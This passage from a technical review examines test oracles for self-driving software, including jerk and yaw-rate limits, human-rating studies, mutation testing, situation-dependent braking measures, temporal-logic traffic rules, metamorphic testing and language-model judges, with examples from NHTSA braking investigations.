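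Kim and colleagues record every message between the simulator and the ADS, so an engineer can replay a failure exactly and look for its cause, even if it never happens again. To find out how often the failure happens, the engineer still has to run new simulations of the scenario.

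## Do motion limits agree with human judgement and find real faults?

Repeating a test shows whether its verdict is stable, not whether it is correct. To check correctness, researchers either ask people to judge the same drives or insert faults into the driving software and see whether the oracle detects them. These checks measure different things, because a car with no software defect may brake more sharply than its passengers like, and a car with a serious defect may drive smoothly through a red light.

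Jahangirova and colleagues examined both questions in an early attempt to build an oracle from measures of driving quality. They did not test jerk or yaw rate, so their results are only indirect evidence about limits like Txt2Sce's.

### From 126 metrics to 26

The search for metrics began with research on human drivers, such as experiments on how phone calls or tiredness affect driving. A database query returned 4,582 papers, and after several rounds of selection, 281 of them yielded 126 metrics. Most of the metrics combine a basic quantity with a statistic. For example, 90 papers used the standard deviation of lane position, but only one used average jerk.

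Jerk may be rare in the papers Jahangirova and colleagues selected partly because they excluded those whose metrics concerned the driver's body or perception, such as heart rate, eye movements and comfort. Jerk is mainly a comfort measure, so its rarity is weak evidence about how well it predicts a rough ride.

They then removed metrics that only one paper had used, including jerk, and metrics that their simulator couldn't supply. Yaw rate was never on the list. The remaining 26 metrics cover speed, acceleration, braking, throttle, steering, lane position, and the number of crashes and line crossings.

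In the Udacity simulator, a single car drives around a closed track at 16 to 48 km/h. A neural network called DAVE-2 steers it using camera images. The track has no other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights, so the car only has to stay in its lane.

### What viewers considered bad driving

Jahangirova and colleagues showed video clips of 10 to 15 seconds to 63 licensed drivers, mostly students and researchers in computing and engineering. Each questionnaire contained five clips of the normal network, five of a damaged version and, as an attention check, one of a crash or off-road drive. Participants rated the driving from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent).

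The raters agreed only moderately, with most questionnaires scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Each clip had about five raters on average, so even a perfect metric could not have matched the average ratings exactly.

The table shows how some of the metrics correlated with the average rating across 96 clips. A negative value means viewers gave lower ratings as the metric rose.

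| Metric | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Variation in acceleration | −0.22 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
| Average acceleration | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.23 | 0.28 |
| Variation in speed | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.41 | −0.03 |

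Across the three tracks, 38 of the 77 correlations between driving metrics and viewers' ratings were statistically significant, far more than the four or so expected by chance. Average distance from the lane centre accounts for about 41% of the variation in ratings (0.64 squared), but variation in acceleration accounts for only about 6%. Average acceleration went with better ratings on one track and slightly worse ratings on the other two, so a single limit on it could not match viewers' opinions on all three tracks.

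The viewers also watched on a screen, so they could see a car drift out of its lane but couldn't feel it jolt. Their ratings are better evidence about visible mistakes than about comfort. Measuring comfort requires experiments with passengers who are moving.

### Pass/fail verdicts and perceived safety

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common pass/fail rule, which fails a car when it leaves its lane, matches people's sense of safety. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, they had 50 people experience simulated drives through a virtual-reality headset.

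Participants watched drives in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, first on an ordinary screen, then through the headset from outside the car and from the driver's seat. For each view, they rated one drive without obstacles and one with obstacles on a scale from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

People rated passing drives as safer than failing ones, so the rule captures something they care about. But it treats all failures alike, while people rated failing drives as much less safe when there were obstacles. In passing drives, obstacles made no significant difference. The p-value for the effect in failing drives (3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) overstates the certainty, because the test assumes that ratings are independent, although each participant gave many. The drives with obstacles also took place on a different road, which may account for part of the effect.

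Birchler and colleagues also show two drives that satisfy the rule although few people would call them safe. In one, the car ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h and heads for solid posts. In the other, it runs a red light without leaving its lane.

Human judgement also depends on the circumstances. Participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard (p = 0.013), although the software still steered. The headset made no significant difference (p = 0.16). A tester who wants to calibrate an oracle against human judgement therefore has to decide whether participants should be passengers, supervisors or onlookers.

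The people judging an automated car's driving may be in another car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which people merged into traffic near an automated vehicle without knowing that it was automated. They merged ahead of it about as often as they did ahead of a human driver, but they felt less safe, and some described the other car as unpredictable, aggressive or reckless. Limits on the automated car's jerk and yaw rate might not reveal this, because a car can close a gap smoothly.

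Direct evidence linking jerk to perceived safety is limited. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) reports signs that drivers of a partially automated car felt less safe when its path had more jerk. The analysis was exploratory and covered one overtaking scenario, and the researchers warn that the result may not apply elsewhere.

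### Ratings of difficult situations

Newer studies compare human judgement with EPDMS, the successor to NAVSIM's original score. EPDMS combines comfort limits with rules on collisions, lanes and progress, so a poor match with human judgement doesn't necessarily mean the comfort limits are wrong.

In *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), an expert chose between two paths for the same scene, one driven by a human and one taken from a library. EPDMS gave the higher score to the expert's choice in only 41.4% of 1,166 pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

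However, Song and colleagues selected pairs in which they expected EPDMS to be wrong. In 503 of them, both paths had perfect scores for everything except progress, and the library path made more progress, so EPDMS was bound to prefer it. The expert chose the human's path in 304 of these cases. The only annotator was the paper's main author, so the labels may also reflect one person's taste. Song and colleagues left comfort out of the comparison because it is hard to judge by eye, so the 41.4% is evidence against the lane and progress rules, not the motion limits.

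In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) later removed 304 of these pairs as too ambiguous. EPDMS agreed with the expert on 56.5% of the remaining 862. Removing pairs can't explain the whole improvement, because agreement would have risen only to 56.0% even if EPDMS had been wrong on every removed pair. The two teams must also have calculated the scores or treated the labels slightly differently.

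Sun and colleagues built their own dataset by asking annotators whether a human driver's behaviour was reasonable in its context. The labels cover 10,732 stretches of real driving, cut into 33,577 two-second windows. On a test set of 1,083 windows, EPDMS reached an AUC of 57.7%, which means it ranks a random reasonable window above a random unreasonable one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

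EPDMS did even worse as a pass/fail test. With a pass mark of 0.7, its verdicts matched the annotators' on 67% of windows. Passing every window would have matched on 77%, because the annotators considered only 23% unreasonable. Again, the researchers had deliberately collected drives that scored badly under the rules. EPDMS would probably do better on ordinary traffic, where blocked lanes and other reasons to bend a rule are less common.

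Waymo's raters penalise sudden braking less than late reactions. According to *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents rare situations from the company's driving logs, each planned path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for unsafe or illegal behaviour or a late reaction, and 1 for inefficient driving or for unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking. A kinematic oracle with a single jerk limit would flag a car that brakes too abruptly for a falling scooter, but might pass one that reacts too late.

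### Damaging the software on purpose

Human ratings can't show whether an oracle finds software faults, because a viewer doesn't know what caused the bad driving. Mutation testing avoids this problem by introducing the faults deliberately.

In mutation testing, a tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small artificial fault (Shin, 2026, *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*). The fault might be a minus sign in place of a plus sign in ordinary software, or some changed weights or disabled neurons in a neural network. The tester runs the same tests on the original and the mutants. A test detects, or "kills", a mutant if the test's outcome on the mutant differs from its outcome on the original. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them.

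Mutation testing can evaluate an oracle as well as a set of tests. If the scenarios stay the same, the share of mutants the oracle flags measures its sensitivity, and how often it flags the original software measures its false alarm rate.

Jahangirova and colleagues made 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of another steering network, Chauffeur. They discarded 39 of the 100 because they crashed or crossed a line, failures that a much simpler oracle would catch. That left 28 mutants of DAVE-2 and 33 of Chauffeur.

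### Choosing thresholds by optimisation

Instead of taking thresholds from earlier studies, Jahangirova and colleagues calculated them from drives by the healthy network. If an oracle may raise no false alarms, the best threshold for a metric that rises as driving gets worse is the highest value the healthy network produced:

$$t_i^*=\max_{x\in X} m_i^D(x)$$

Here D is the healthy network, X is the set of road stretches and $m_i$ is the metric. A lower threshold would flag a healthy drive, and a higher one could not catch any more mutants.

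One unusual healthy drive can push this threshold so high that it misses most mutants. The more general version therefore allows the oracle to flag a small share ε of the healthy network's stretches. It looks for the thresholds that flag as many of a mutant M's stretches as possible:

$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\big|\{x: m_i^M(x)>t_i \text{ for some } i\}\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\big|\{x: m_i^D(x)>t_i \text{ for some } i\}\big|}{|X|}\le\varepsilon$$

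The vertical bars denote the number of stretches. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, chooses which healthy stretches may raise false alarms. It must keep the required number of healthy stretches free of alarms, and it satisfies as many as it can of the conditions that a given mutant be flagged in a given place.

The same idea could replace a borrowed jerk limit. A tester could run a trusted version of the software through a set of scenarios, record the highest jerk in each, and flag later versions that exceed those values. This would help check whether an update has made the driving worse. It would not show whether the trusted version was smooth, because any roughness in its driving would raise the threshold.

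Thresholds tuned on labelled data also need testing on new data. Sun and colleagues searched for the cut-offs for EPDMS's individual rules that best reproduced their annotators' labels, and reached 93.8% agreement. But for drives the annotators had called reasonable, they ignored any rule that scored below its cut-off. The calculation therefore used the labels it was meant to reproduce, so the figure doesn't show how well such cut-offs would work on unlabelled drives.

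### How many mutants did the oracle detect?

Jahangirova and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing thresholds with DAVE-2 and testing them on Chauffeur. They built oracles of different sizes, adding metrics in order of how much independent variation each contributed. This order had little to do with the viewers' ratings. Average distance from the lane centre, which matched the ratings best, came 22nd out of 23, while variation in speed, which had almost no overall correlation with them, came fourth.

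They counted a mutant as detected if the oracle flagged at least one stretch of its drive. The printed percentages imply that the track had 28 stretches. These are some of the results:

| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on healthy Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| 2 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 33 (48%) |
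| 2 | 3 of 28 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| 5 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| 7 | 1 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| 7 | 0 of 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

The best results range from detecting 73% of mutants with no false alarms to detecting all of them with a 7% false-alarm rate. A single metric detected almost none, so combining several helps.

The 100% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mutant counts as detected if it sets off one alarm anywhere on the track, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of stretches flagged. The two-metric oracle that caught every mutant also flagged healthy Chauffeur on two stretches, so healthy Chauffeur would count as detected too under the rule used for mutants. A tester might still tell them apart if the mutants set off many more alarms, but Jahangirova and colleagues don't report how many each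 one set off. The 73% result is stronger evidence, because that oracle flagged 24 mutants and did not flag the healthy network.

Even that result needs a second test, because it comes from one of 28 combinations of oracle size and allowed false alarms, and the researchers picked that combination after seeing how each one performed on Chauffeur. In the last two rows of the table, which use the same seven metrics, changing the allowance on DAVE-2 by one stretch changed the number of false alarms on Chauffeur from none to 11. No false alarms on 28 stretches is also still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, if the stretches are independent.

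### From mutants to real faults

The mutation results show that a few motion and lane-position metrics can often detect a change in how a network drives, but not that the change is dangerous. Shin distinguishes a mutant that only alters the car's control commands ("weakly killed") from one that makes the car break a safety requirement the original met ("strongly killed"). If safety on this track means avoiding crashes and staying within the lines, all the mutants in the final test are only weakly killed, because Jahangirova and colleagues had already removed the strongly killed ones.

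Artificial faults may also differ from the ones that developers make. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests that catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Researchers have confirmed this for conventional software, but Shin says that it still needs to be confirmed for driving systems. Many of their failures arise between modules, for example when the planner receives outdated or incomplete information from perception. Shin therefore proposes altering the messages between modules, such as by hiding an obstacle from the planner for one second. An oracle based on jerk might detect the late, hard braking that follows, but if the obstacle stayed hidden, the car could drive smoothly until the collision.

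Motion signals are also an imperfect substitute for checking for a failure directly. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests, in half of which the car left its lane. The strongest steering measure had a correlation of 0.44 with leaving the lane, and measures of how often the stability control intervened reached about 0.35. Road length had a much stronger correlation, at −0.71. Sixteen features passed the researchers' cut-off of 0.3, and none of them measured speed or acceleration. A tester who wants to know whether the car left its lane should therefore check its position.

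An alarm can also have causes outside the driving software. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns against scenarios that exceed the car's normal capabilities, since failing them doesn't indicate a defect. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a defect only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This removes many failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it could also discard a real defect that only one simulator is detailed enough to expose.

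A more direct test of jerk and yaw-rate limits would use defects that developers have already found and fixed. A tester could run the same scenarios several times on the versions before and after each fix. The oracle has detected the defect if it flags the faulty version and passes the repaired one. If it flags both equally often, its alarms may reflect a rough ride but are not evidence of that defect. The three Autoware defects that Ji and colleagues describe would not suit this test because they kept the car from setting off. The smoothness limits might have flagged only the repaired version, when it made its first turn.

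## Which failures need more than motion limits to judge?

A motion log shows how a car moved but not what was on the road around it. Motion limits alone therefore miss some serious failures and flag some good decisions as failures.

### The same log with opposite verdicts

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) begins to brake 13 m from a child standing in the road. Its deceleration rises to 6 m/s² within half a second and stays there until the car stops, 2.2 m short of the child. On another day, the same car brakes identically on an empty road because its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle.

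| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk, one-second average (m/s³) | Distance to the child (m) | Obstacle on the empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | none |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | −6 | −6 | 8.3 | none |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | −6 | −6 | 4.8 | none |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −6 | 0 | 2.8 | none |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 6 | 2.2 | none |

If a car brakes identically for a child in one run and for a shadow in another, a kinematic oracle can't distinguish the runs because it checks only the motion. Txt2Sce's jerk limit and nuPlan's braking limit flag both, which is a false alarm in the run with the child. Raising the limits enough to allow braking for the child also allows it for the shadow, so the oracle then misses a failure. Changing the filter or averaging period doesn't help, because any calculation gives the same result for identical motion data.

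Gentler driving causes the same problem:

| What the log shows | Right when | Wrong when | Verdict of motion limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking from 10 m/s | a child is in the road | the road is empty | flagged both times |
| Standing still for a minute | the light is red | the light is green and the way is clear | passes both times |
| Steady driving at 10 m/s | the light is green | the light is red | passes both times |

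A car that never moves passes every motion limit, however strict, so Txt2Sce needed its separate check to catch the 185 failures to start.

Smooth violations also happen on real roads. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the US road safety agency NHTSA on six reports of Teslas that entered junctions against a red light and crashed into other vehicles. The cars were using Full Self-Driving, which a human driver has to supervise. Motion limits might have detected the impacts, but they would probably have missed the red-light violations if the junctions had been empty.

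In another investigation, NHTSA describes a driverless Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop arm extended while students were getting off. A car can pass a bus illegally without any sudden movement. Waymo changed its software, but according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), reports of cars passing stopped school buses continued, and regulators were examining whether the fix had worked.

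### Over-reacting to cut-ins

An October 2026 assessment shows how a car can be overcautious in one situation and dangerous in another. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the successor to the version that Ji and colleagues used. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so perception errors can't explain the results.

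In one test, another vehicle changed lanes in front of the car. The car went through 36 such cases three times each and passed because it had no collisions in the 108 runs. But Liu and colleagues classed its response as conservative or ultra-conservative in 88 of those runs (81%).

The car braked about equally hard whatever the situation required. Liu and colleagues calculated the deceleration needed to avoid a collision in each run, which ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². The car's average deceleration was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s². A limit on average braking would therefore barely distinguish a cut-in that required almost no braking from one that required an emergency response.

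The 81% figure depends partly on how Liu and colleagues combine their measures. Of the runs, 92% were conservative or ultra-conservative when judged by time-to-collision (TTC) alone, but only 50% were when judged by how much of the original gap remained. Liu and colleagues classify a run as ultra-conservative if it is ultra-conservative on either measure, unless the other measure shows that the car came too close.

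In other tests, the same software collided in 109 of 153 runs when an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. It never steered away, and its sideways speed never exceeded 6 millimetres per second, so its steering would have passed any yaw-rate limit. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of cases. It passed only 6 of the 14 tests, and in simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

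Overcautious driving can also block traffic. In one run, the car had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the junction to let a crossing car through. The crossing car was facing a red light, which the prediction software hadn't taken into account.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found overcautious behaviour in their tests of four open-source driving systems. They call it a minor deficiency because it preserves safety, although it can cause congestion. That judgement is reasonable if other road users have enough time and space to respond, but investigations of real vehicles have found cases where they didn't.

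### When unexpected braking injures people

NHTSA (2024) investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company, after reports that its cars braked hard for no good reason. Cruise supplied records of 7,632 hard-braking events, selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 events selected. Four of the crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian, and caused an injury. Cruise recalled its software in August 2024.

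NHTSA (2025) found that hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. Zoox described two of them. In Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist moving between lanes came up quickly from behind, and the car wrongly anticipated a collision and braked. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect because such situations were rare and the harm was minor, but it eventually filed a recall. NAVSIM's fault rule, which excuses every collision from behind, would have cleared the car both times.

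By contrast, NHTSA (2026) closed its case on Tesla's "phantom braking" in June 2026 without a recall. It counted 25,900 reported incidents among about 695,000 cars but identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, a deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s². They stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard low but didn't rule out a defect.

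NHTSA also opened an engineering analysis of automatic emergency braking in two Honda models after drivers complained that the cars braked with no apparent obstruction ahead.

| Vehicles | Incidents counted | Crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632, mostly selected by braking thresholds | 10, four with injuries | recall |
| Zoox robotaxis and test cars | 4 collisions | 4, three with injuries | recall |
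| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900, from complaints and company data | none identified | closed without a recall |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475, from complaints and company data | 3, with 8 people injured | engineering analysis opened |

These counts can't be turned into comparable crash rates, because some come from braking thresholds and others from complaints. Complaints about Tesla also rose with publicity. But the records show that the number of hard stops is a poor indicator of harm.

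The traffic behind the car makes much of the difference. Suppose a car suddenly loses a speed of Δv and then continues. A driver behind, travelling at the same original speed, brakes in the same way but t seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by

$$\Delta d = \Delta v \cdot t$$

If the car loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the follower reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10 m. A driver 60 m behind on a motorway still has 50 m left, but a motorcyclist 5 m behind hits the car. The car's motion log is the same in both cases. A test for unnecessary braking should therefore include a vehicle close behind, and the oracle should record the gap.

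### Limits that depend on the situation

One remedy is to keep the numerical limits but calculate them for each situation. The simplest of these, like Lab2Car's braking limits, depend only on speed, so they can be checked from the motion log alone. They account for the same movement having different effects at different speeds, but they can't show whether the car was reacting to a child or a shadow.

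Liu and colleagues instead compare the car's braking with what the situation required. For a pedestrian, they calculate the constant deceleration needed to leave a clearance of 4 m, written $d_4$, and the deceleration needed to leave only 0.75 m, written $d_{0.75}$. The car's average deceleration d then gets a value of

$$n = \frac{d_4 - d}{d_4 - d_{0.75}}$$

Values from 0 to 1 are normal. Higher values mean that the car braked too softly, and values below −0.5 count as ultra-conservative.

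In the example with the child, the car's average deceleration is 5.2 m/s². With the child 13 m ahead, the two reference decelerations are 5.6 and 4.1 m/s², and n is about 0.2, so the braking is normal. If the child had been standing 40 m ahead, the reference decelerations would be 1.4 and 1.3 m/s², and the same braking would give an n of about −33. On the empty road, n is undefined because there is no child to keep clear of, so a tester needs a separate rule for braking without a cause.

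Liu and colleagues use this measure only to diagnose behaviour. Their classification uses a similar one for TTC, with two reference responses, one that starts braking at once and one that starts 1.5 seconds later:

$$n_{TTC} = \frac{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{min}}{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{1.5}}$$

$T_{min}$ is the lowest TTC in the run, and $T_0$ and $T_{1.5}$ are the lowest values that the two references would have reached. If $T_0$ is 2 seconds and $T_{1.5}$ is 0.5 seconds, a car with a $T_{min}$ of 1 second scores 0.5, which is normal. A car with a $T_{min}$ of 8 seconds scores −1, which is ultra-conservative.

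A limit of this kind can also show when waiting is unnecessary. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) measure how quickly a car accelerates and brakes, then calculate when it can safely cross a junction. It can go if it would clear the junction before a crossing car driving at the speed limit could arrive, and if it has room to stop behind any vehicle beyond the junction. For example, if the car needs 5 seconds to clear the junction and the speed limit is 14 m/s (50 km/h), the crossing car must be at least 70 m away. It would be dangerous to set off when the crossing car is 40 m away and overcautious to wait when it is 300 m away.

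Li and colleagues start each test from a situation in which they have calculated that a safe response exists. Their results for four driving systems showed significant discrepancies with the systems' scores on CARLA's public leaderboard. The leaderboard also uses different scenarios, so the discrepancies don't come from the oracle alone.

Somebody still has to choose the numbers in limits that depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues take some of theirs from laws and studies of human driving, but they call many others "engineering calibrations". By one of these, a cut-in counts as conservative if the car keeps at least 60% of the original gap. The median in their 108 runs was 60%, so a small change to this boundary could reclassify many runs. Using the oracle also requires identifying which road user the car should have reacted to. This is usually obvious in a scripted scenario but may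 not be in dense traffic.

### Traffic rules written in temporal logic

A red light needs a rule rather than a limit. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how events follow one another. Two of its operators are G, which means "at every moment", and F with a time range, which means "at some moment within this range". A basic rule for red lights is

$$G(\text{light is red} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{car crosses the stop line})$$

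where ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A program can check this at every row of a log that includes the traffic light and the stop line. The smooth run through the red light breaks the rule, while the same run through a green light satisfies it.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides each rule into a premise that states when the rule applies and a conclusion that states the required behaviour. Exceptions belong in the premise, so to let ambulances cross on red, a tester would add "and the vehicle is not an ambulance on an emergency call" there.

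Rules can also catch a car that never moves. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives one that, in simplified form, reads

$$G\big((\text{light is green} \wedge \text{way is clear}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,100]}\,\text{car is moving}\big)$$

The car has to set off within 100 time units of the premise becoming true. A program can check this with a counter that starts at that moment and resets when the car moves. If the counter passes 100, the car has broken the rule.

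Traffic rules are worth checking as well as collisions, because tests by Li and colleagues (2024) found both accidents and traffic violations in four widely used driving systems. But the result depends on how well the law has been translated into rules a program can check. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to turn traffic laws into temporal logic, points out that legal texts are unstructured and assume a lot of knowledge about the world.

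A rule about turning right on red shows what can go wrong. The Chinese law quoted in *ROMAN* (2026) permits drivers to turn right on red if they don't hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. The formula printed with it has the form

$$(\text{red} \wedge \text{turning right} \wedge \text{no one has priority}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,k]}(\text{speed} > s)$$

The formula requires the car to exceed the speed s within k time units, whereas the law only permits it to go. A cautious driver who waits for green obeys the law but violates the formula, so an oracle that used the formula would raise a false alarm.

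Vague legal wording also has to be given numerical values. *SanDRA* (2025) formalises a German rule that drivers must stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The safe distance depends on an assumed reaction time. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, the required gap is 10 m for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and 23 m for 1.15 seconds, the time Tran and colleagues' reference driver takes to start braking. A car following at 15 m therefore obeys the rule only if the shorter reaction time is assumed.

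The same paragraph of the German regulations forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason. This is close to the rule an oracle needs for phantom braking, but a tester would still have to list the compelling reasons. If the list omitted one, the oracle would raise false alarms when a car braked hard for that reason.

### Comparing two related runs

A tester can sometimes find a fault without deciding what correct driving looks like, by using a metamorphic relation. This describes how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. For example, the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x, so a program that calculates sines must give the same answer for both. A tester can check this without knowing the right answer.

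For driving, a tester could run the scenario with the child, then again without the child. The hard braking should disappear in the second run. If the car brakes equally hard in both runs, something other than the child is triggering the braking. The tester doesn't have to decide how hard a car should brake for a child. The oracle needs only the two motion logs and a record of which run included the child.

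Liu and colleagues' results show what such a comparison can reveal, although they didn't design their tests for this. A reasonable relation is that a car should brake harder when a cut-in is much more urgent. The situation required braking at 2.18 m/s² in one run and 4.88 m/s² in another, but the car braked at about 2.0 m/s² in both. It avoided a collision both times, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

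Another relation is based on scenario difficulty. Li and colleagues treat one scenario as harder than another if a system that passes the first should also pass the second. Passing the harder scenario but failing the easier one points to a fault. It also shows that testers can't always skip easier scenarios to save time.

However, a car that is wrong in the same way in both runs satisfies many relations. If a tester changes the weather and expects the same behavior, a car that runs the red light in both sun and rain passes. A car that never moves satisfies every relation that requires the two runs to match.

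The method also needs at least twice as many simulations and a tolerance, because two runs of the same scenario can differ by chance. In the cut-in test, Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and classed three runs as aggressive, each from a different case. A tester who ran each case once with a small change and once without it might have mistaken a chance difference for an effect of the change. Repeating both versions several times reduces this risk but requires even more simulations.

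### Language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge a drive more as a person would. A tester gives it pictures from the run, perhaps with the speed and acceleration, and asks whether the braking was reasonable. The pictures show a child in one run and an empty road in the other. The tester doesn't have to write a rule for every possible reason to brake.

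In *DriveCritic*, Song and colleagues trained such a model to choose the better of two paths through the same scene. It matched the choices of their single expert more often than existing scores did, but it may just have learned that person's preferences.

Language models can also misread traffic situations, as DeepSeek sometimes did with the accident reports for Txt2Sce. Newer models probably do better, but a mistake about a road user's position can reverse a verdict. For example, a model that places a child on the pavement instead of in the road would judge correct braking to be unnecessary.

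Even a fairly accurate model raises many false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose 92 of Txt2Sce's 1,832 runs, or 5%, contain a real fault, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the faulty runs and 90% of the sound ones. It would catch 83 faulty runs but also flag 174 sound ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

Poor reproducibility is another weakness. A model's verdict on the same drive may change when a tester rephrases the question or when the model is updated. Testers can reduce these problems by keeping the model version and wording constant and by checking a sample of the verdicts by hand.

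*SanDRA* uses a language model to propose driving actions and a formal method to check them against traffic rules because, according to the paper, putting the rules in the model's instructions can lead to ambiguous interpretations. *TR2MTL* uses a language model to translate the rules into formulas before testing begins. An expert can then correct each formula once, whereas a model judging the runs may make a new mistake in any of them.

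### The case for simple limits

Defenders of simple limits can point out that every alternative needs information missing from a basic motion log, such as the state of the traffic lights, a second run or pictures of the scene. A motion limit works on almost any log, takes very little computing time and always gives the same result on the same data. An engineer who disagrees with the result can find the row that exceeded the limit and check the calculation by hand.

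Motion limits also work well as a first filter. In the Cruise investigation, thresholds selected the hard-braking events from a huge amount of driving, and NHTSA then analysed the data and the crashes. The thresholds couldn't separate justified from unjustified braking, but they made the data manageable. A tester could filter simulation runs the same way and apply a traffic rule or a language model only to the flagged runs. Failures without abrupt motion, such as running a red light smoothly, would still need a separate check on every run.

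Formica, Pantelic and colleagues (2023), in *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller*, show that fixed limits can be useful during development. They spent eight months building a cruise controller, which keeps a car at a chosen speed, and tested 21 versions. The main limits were −3.5 to 5 m/s² for acceleration and 10 m/s³ for jerk, and another limit covered how abruptly the car pitched forwards or backwards. The controller also had to bring the car to within 3 km/h of the chosen speed in 30 seconds. A car that never moves would stay within the motion limits but fail this requirement.

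An automated search found a failing test for 14 of the 21 versions, in about four minutes on average. The count includes failures to reach the chosen speed, so it can't be attributed to motion limits alone. But the notes on individual versions describe specific improvements to the motion. For example, one change stopped the throttle signal from falling too low, which had caused a large spike in jerk.

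These tests took place on a straight road with no other traffic, so they could not show whether a car would brake for a child or stop at a red light. The limits for acceleration and pitch also rest on limited evidence, because Formica and colleagues set them by trying different manoeuvres on two members of their own team in a driving simulator.

The defence is strongest for regression testing, in which developers rerun the same tests after each software change to check whether anything got worse. Because the scenario stays the same, they can compare the two versions directly. If peak jerk rises from 2 to 6 m/s³ after an update, the change deserves attention even if nobody knows the right limit for that scenario.

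Higher jerk can result from safer driving. If the old version of the software hits a child without braking and the new version stops in time, the new version has higher jerk, and a test that compares only jerk would rate it as worse. Developers therefore need to compare collisions and rule violations first, and compare smoothness only between runs that are otherwise acceptable.

The situation may also change when the car drives differently. If a new version reaches a junction two seconds later, a scripted oncoming car may already have passed, making the ride smoother only because the car had nothing to react to. Rong and colleagues compared fixed scripts with a method that adjusts surrounding traffic during the run. Across six types of scenario, fixed scripts produced the intended interaction in 10 of 18 trials on average, while adjusted traffic produced it in all 18. But because adjusted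 traffic responds to the car, two software versions may face slightly different manoeuvres. With either method, developers should confirm that the interaction took place in both runs before comparing jerk.
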